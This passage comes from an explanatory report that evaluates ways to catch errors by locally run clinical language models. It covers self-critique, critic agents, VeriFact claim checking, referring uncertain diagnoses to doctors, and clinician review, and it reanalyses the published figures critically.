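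Another possibility is that the new prompt changed which level each model favoured. In 34 of the 78 cases, either of two neighbouring levels counted as correct. Always choosing the second most urgent level would have been right in 48 cases (61.5%), which is better than Mistral's first score and both of DeepSeek's. Accuracy could therefore change a lot without any change in how well the models processed the cases.

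The shorter format also raised the share of Gemma's explanations with no invented clinical details from 43.6% to 74.4%. That is a large improvement, though a shorter text has less room for invented details. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was strict. It rightly flagged an "elevated INR", a blood-clotting result that the patient had never mentioned. It also flagged possible postpartum depression in a new father. Fathers can become depressed after a birth, but Marimuthu and colleagues call this biologically impossible and cite the flag as evidence that the judge is reliable.

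### Letting the model criticise its own answer

Self-critique adds a second step in which the model looks for errors in its own answer. In Med-HEAL, Liao and colleagues' version, the model first answers the question. It then receives the record, the question and its answer, and looks for the most serious error. If it finds none, the answer stands. Otherwise the software fetches an example from the patient with the most similar discharge summary, and the model uses the example and its own description of the error to rewrite the answer in two or three sentences. Finally, the model checks the rewrite and keeps the original if the rewrite is worse.

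The main results include a correction for GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge. The last column below applies the same correction to the self-critique scores in the table above.

| Corrected accuracy | Without self-critique | With it, as published | p-value | With it, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 0.11 | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (distilled) | 76.9% | 85.9% | below 0.001 | 83.1% |
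| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% | 94.1% | 0.024 | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 92.8% | 0.02 | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 98.0% | 0.07 | 97.5% |

In the published figures, three models improved significantly with self-critique, while Qwen3-8B and BioMistral did not. The published scores with self-critique should match the recalculated ones, but they differ for every model. The paper describes the published figures as the best results, so they may come from other runs or variants. Picking the best variant on the same questions would also exaggerate the benefit. DeepSeek gains at least 6 points in both sets of scores, so its improvement is fairly convincing. Qwen2.5 gains 1 point in one set and 5 in the other, and BioMistral's small gain in the published scores becomes a loss in the recalculated ones.

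The critique is probably the useful part, since examples alone helped so little. But Liao and colleagues published no results for self-critique without an example, or for simply asking for a shorter answer. Short rewrites may also be easier for GPT-4o to match with the reference answers. Because the study graded whole answers as right or wrong, it can't show whether the model removed hallucinations or filled in omissions.

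Self-critique may miss whatever the model overlooked on the first reading, such as a penicillin allergy, because the same model is rereading the same text. The extra steps also roughly tripled the time per question. On one 24 GB card, Qwen2.5-7B went from about 5 seconds to 17, and Qwen3-8B from 10–15 seconds to 38. That is acceptable for a single question but could cause queues on a shared machine.

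### Adding a second critic

A separate critic might catch errors that the first model missed. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a diagnostic agent, a program in which a language model chooses each step, such as questioning the patient or ordering a blood test. The agent ran on GLM-4.5-Air, a 2025 open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. Adding a critic that questioned the agent's list of possible diagnoses lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 87.1%.

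*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports that safeguards built into agent systems filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, but hallucinations remained common. The agents used more than ten times as many tokens as the models did alone.

Model judges are at least fast. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in medicine, describes one that graded a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. Its scores agreed well with the physicians' (0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). But these scores were for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, and a judge can give a summary the same good scores as physicians do while missing its one wrong dose. The judge was also a closed OpenAI model, so a fully local system can't use it.

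### Comparing each claim with the record

A check can also compare every statement with the patient's record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested VeriFact, a system that does this with a local model, on hospital stays from MIMIC-III, an older version of the MIMIC database. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, stored in 4 bits, splits both the text being checked and the patient's notes into simple claims. For each claim in the text, the software searches the notes by wording and by meaning, reranks the results and keeps up to 50 facts with their dates and sources. Llama then classifies the claim as supported, not supported (the facts contradict it or support only part of it) or not addressed.

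In one example, Llama wrote in a summary that doctors had put a patient on a breathing machine because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact marked this claim as not supported because, according to the retrieved notes, they had done so for a procedure. It also found no mention in the notes of the patient vomiting, which the summary had claimed. It marked the other 28 claims as supported, except for one about a history of heart muscle disease.

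To test VeriFact, researchers had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which was either a whole sentence or a single claim. The researchers took the majority label as correct and had additional physicians settle the remaining disagreements. For summaries written by Llama, VeriFact's best settings agreed with the final labels on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of claims.

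Chung and colleagues compare this with the agreement between two clinicians, 84.7% for sentences and 88.5% for claims, and suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician. The comparison favours VeriFact because it was scored against a majority label, which is more reliable than one clinician's. If two clinicians each label 92% of sentences correctly, make independent mistakes and have only two labels to choose from, they would agree on only about 85% (0.92² + 0.08²). By the same rough calculation, 88.5% agreement on claims means that each clinician is right about 94% of the time. VeriFact therefore seems to be about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims.

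Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well the system finds errors. If 90% of statements are supported, as in the example, a program that marks everything as supported will agree with the clinicians 90% of the time. Clinicians also agree with each other least about errors. When at least one of them had marked a statement as not supported, average agreement was only 31 to 34%. If three people split two against one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%. A hospital could therefore get a warning that two of its own doctors would dispute.

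VeriFact's accuracy rose with the number of retrieved facts and was still rising at 50, the most the hardware allowed. A search that misses the relevant entry can make a true claim look unsupported. Outdated entries can make a false claim look supported, because VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true. In the invented record, the 2022 entry would support the false claim that the patient takes lisinopril unless Llama also used the date of the later entry. Changing how the facts were ordered and dated made little difference to VeriFact's results, so the dates may have had little influence.

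VeriFact agreed with clinicians less often on summaries that doctors had written, partly because the doctors knew things that weren't in the notes. It matched the clinicians on only about 79% of statements in these summaries, even when the researchers combined the two negative labels. Its performance could therefore drop after a doctor edits a draft. The labelled statements are available as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), so other developers can test their checkers on them.

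Software can check some claims about medications and test results without using a model to interpret notes. In Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues' *DOSSIER* (2024), a language model turns a claim into a database query. To check whether a patient received a drug that widens blood vessels, the query searches the medication table for drugs of that kind and finds nitroprusside. The result is easy to verify, but the method can't find an allergy that a doctor recorded only in a note.

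VeriFact can't detect omissions because it starts from the statements in the text. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* starts instead from a list of facts that a summary should contain, and uses a jury of several models to check whether they are there. The paper reports that the jury can replicate expert judgment. This method would catch a missing penicillin allergy, provided the allergy is on the list.

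### Declining to answer

A system can also refer the cases it is likely to get wrong to a doctor. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their GLM-4.5-Air agent on MIRA-v2, a set of 551 simulated consultations based on MIMIC-IV patients with one of seven common acute conditions. The agent diagnosed each case five times, and a small embedding model measured how similar the five diagnoses were. The system kept its diagnosis if the similarity score was at least 0.90 and otherwise passed the case to a doctor.

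The agent kept 272 cases, or 49.4%, and got three of them wrong. That is an error rate of 1.1%, compared with 9.4% (52 errors) if it had handled every case. Doctors would have received the other 279 cases, 49 with wrong diagnoses and 230 with correct ones, and would have reviewed about six cases for each error.

More runs made the system more cautious.

| Runs per case, at a threshold of 0.90 | Cases kept | Accuracy in kept cases | Errors in kept cases |
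|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 97.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 98.9% | 3 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 99.6% | 1 |

Going from three runs to ten removed six errors, but it sent about 30 more cases to doctors and more than tripled the computation required. The low error rates are also uncertain, because three errors in 272 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 3.2%.

The model's own probabilities were less useful. Even when the system kept only diagnoses with a probability score of at least 0.98, which left just 22.5% of cases, accuracy was 97.6%.

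A hospital can't simply copy the 0.90 threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, one embedding model kept 62.6% of cases and another kept 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. Harder cases also change the result. On VivaBench, a set of difficult published cases from ten specialty groups, the system had to set aside 68% of cases to reach its best accuracy of 89.9%. Some of the remaining errors came from settling too early on a familiar disease. Other answers marked wrong were arguably correct, such as recognising a heart attack in a patient whose later tests pointed to a different heart condition.

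### Deciding after a single run

Five runs take about five times as much computation as one. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that needs less. The agent uses Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. After one consultation, the software hides the model's reasoning and diagnosis and asks the same model whether the evidence it collected is enough for a diagnosis.

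The model assigns a probability to each of five levels, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The software then averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for 0.5, 0.3 for 0.75 and 0.6 for 1 give a score of 0.875. Before averaging, the software corrects for the model's tendency to assign more probability to certain levels even when it is given no evidence.

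This worked as well as five runs on MIRA-v2. When the system kept the half of cases with the highest scores, 98.9% of them were correct, and 85 of the model's 88 errors were among the cases sent to doctors. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked less well, because more than 60% of the numbers it gave were 1.0 or 0.95, which left no clear cutoff.

| Accuracy in the half of cases kept, Qwen3.5-4B | All cases, one run | Evidence score, one run | Five runs |
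|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2, seven acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Four causes of abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| VivaBench, many specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% | 63.1% |

(The five-run result for VivaBench covers 225 of the 274 cases.)

An answer can receive a high evidence score even when the model has misunderstood the evidence. In one patient with an inflamed gallbladder, all five runs obtained the same ultrasound findings, but the first diagnosed a less serious gallstone problem. It received a score of 0.853, high enough to keep the case. The other four runs were right, so repeating the consultation would have exposed the error.

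Running the model repeatedly doesn't help when it can't interpret the evidence. In three of the five runs on a patient with tuberculosis of the nervous system, the model found the positive tuberculosis test and still named three other diseases. In the other two, it never ordered the test and diagnosed a stroke. Larger models did better on VivaBench, but even DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the cloud, reached only 86.1% in the half of cases kept.

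Missing evidence is a more serious problem for hospitals that can give a model only part of a record. The researchers also tested Qwen3.5-4B on 181 patients with one of two kinds of liver cancer. In the half of cases kept, accuracy was 98.9% with all the evidence, 94.5% without the radiologists' conclusions and 84.6% without any imaging. Many of the remaining errors appeared in all five runs. The 98.9% is less impressive than it looks because every patient in that half had the more common cancer, and a simple keyword search of the imaging reports matched the model's overall accuracy.

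Zhang and colleagues found that agreement between runs fell sharply when they withheld a patient's history, which suggests that repetition does detect missing evidence. Their result probably differs from the liver model's because of the set-up. Their simulated patient could invent answers when it had no history to draw on, so each run might receive different information. The liver model received the same incomplete record every time. A hospital system whose search misses the penicillin allergy would also work from the same incomplete record each time, so it could answer "no known allergies" in all five runs.

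Qiu and colleagues therefore propose a test before a hospital lets the system keep any cases. The hospital runs it on 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses and sets the threshold so that the system keeps half of them. It then calculates a lower limit for the true accuracy in that half, with 95% confidence. If that limit is at least 95%, one run is enough. If not, the hospital tries five runs, and if that also fails, every case goes to a doctor.

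With 300 test cases, the system would keep 150 and could get at most three wrong. In 200 random divisions of the data, a single run passed the test 98% of the time on MIRA-v2 but 17.5% of the time on abdominal pain, where five runs were usually enough to pass. The system never passed on VivaBench, even with a limit of 90%. The rule is sensible, but it protects only patients who resemble the test cases. Among the liver patients, for example, accuracy fell as the share with the rarer cancer rose.

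A system could also decline to answer when the record doesn't settle a question. Scale AI's *CliniCARE-Bench* includes this option in 750 cases based on MIMIC-IV records. An agent can answer yes or no, or say that data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous. The best of 16 systems chose correctly in 76.1% of cases.

All these tests used short answers such as a diagnosis. A summary is harder to check this way because it contains many claims, and two correct summaries can differ in wording and in what they include. A hospital would have to compare runs claim by claim, or hold back a whole summary because of one doubtful sentence.

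### Review by a clinician

A clinician is the most independent check, but thorough checking is slow. Chung and colleagues' clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the 13,290 statements, or about 2.4 minutes per clinician per statement. At that speed, one doctor would need 73 minutes to check a summary with 30 claims. A doctor who knows the patient would be faster, but couldn't search the record for every claim in a ten-minute review.

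Sun and Sun (2026) describe how checking works in practice in *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To*. One of them, a general practitioner in Shenzhen with more than thirty years of experience, used an assistant reportedly based on DeepSeek for three months and recorded what happened. They chose three cases to analyse.

The most instructive example involved a hospital patient with a complex illness. The assistant first favoured a clotting disorder, while specialists later settled on an inflamed spinal cord. After receiving more of the record, the assistant mentioned a specific abnormality on an MRI scan without saying where in the record it was described. The doctor didn't remember it from the radiology reports and took it for a hallucination, but he eventually found similar wording in a neurologist's note.

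A link to the note would have saved him the search. It would also have shown that the finding came from a neurologist's note rather than a radiology report, which matters when he decides how much weight to give it. Sun and Sun recommend that every important claim link to its source and show the document's type and date, and that the display separate recorded facts from the model's inferences.

In another case, the assistant contradicted itself about whether a drug was safe for a teenager with an inherited enzyme deficiency that makes some medicines dangerous. The doctor noticed the contradiction and consulted a trusted drug reference. A fluent and consistent error would have given him no contradiction to notice. In the third case, he asked whether an antibiotic could explain a patient's tiredness, and the assistant gave a useful answer that matched the drug's known side effects.

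The study gives no error rates, and it could include only the problems that the doctor noticed. The Brussels doctor noticed the misreported eye operation, despite giving the answer a thumbs-up, but doctors may miss other errors. A hospital could measure how many errors its staff miss by inserting known errors and omissions into practice summaries, giving doctors their usual time to review them, and counting how many they correct.
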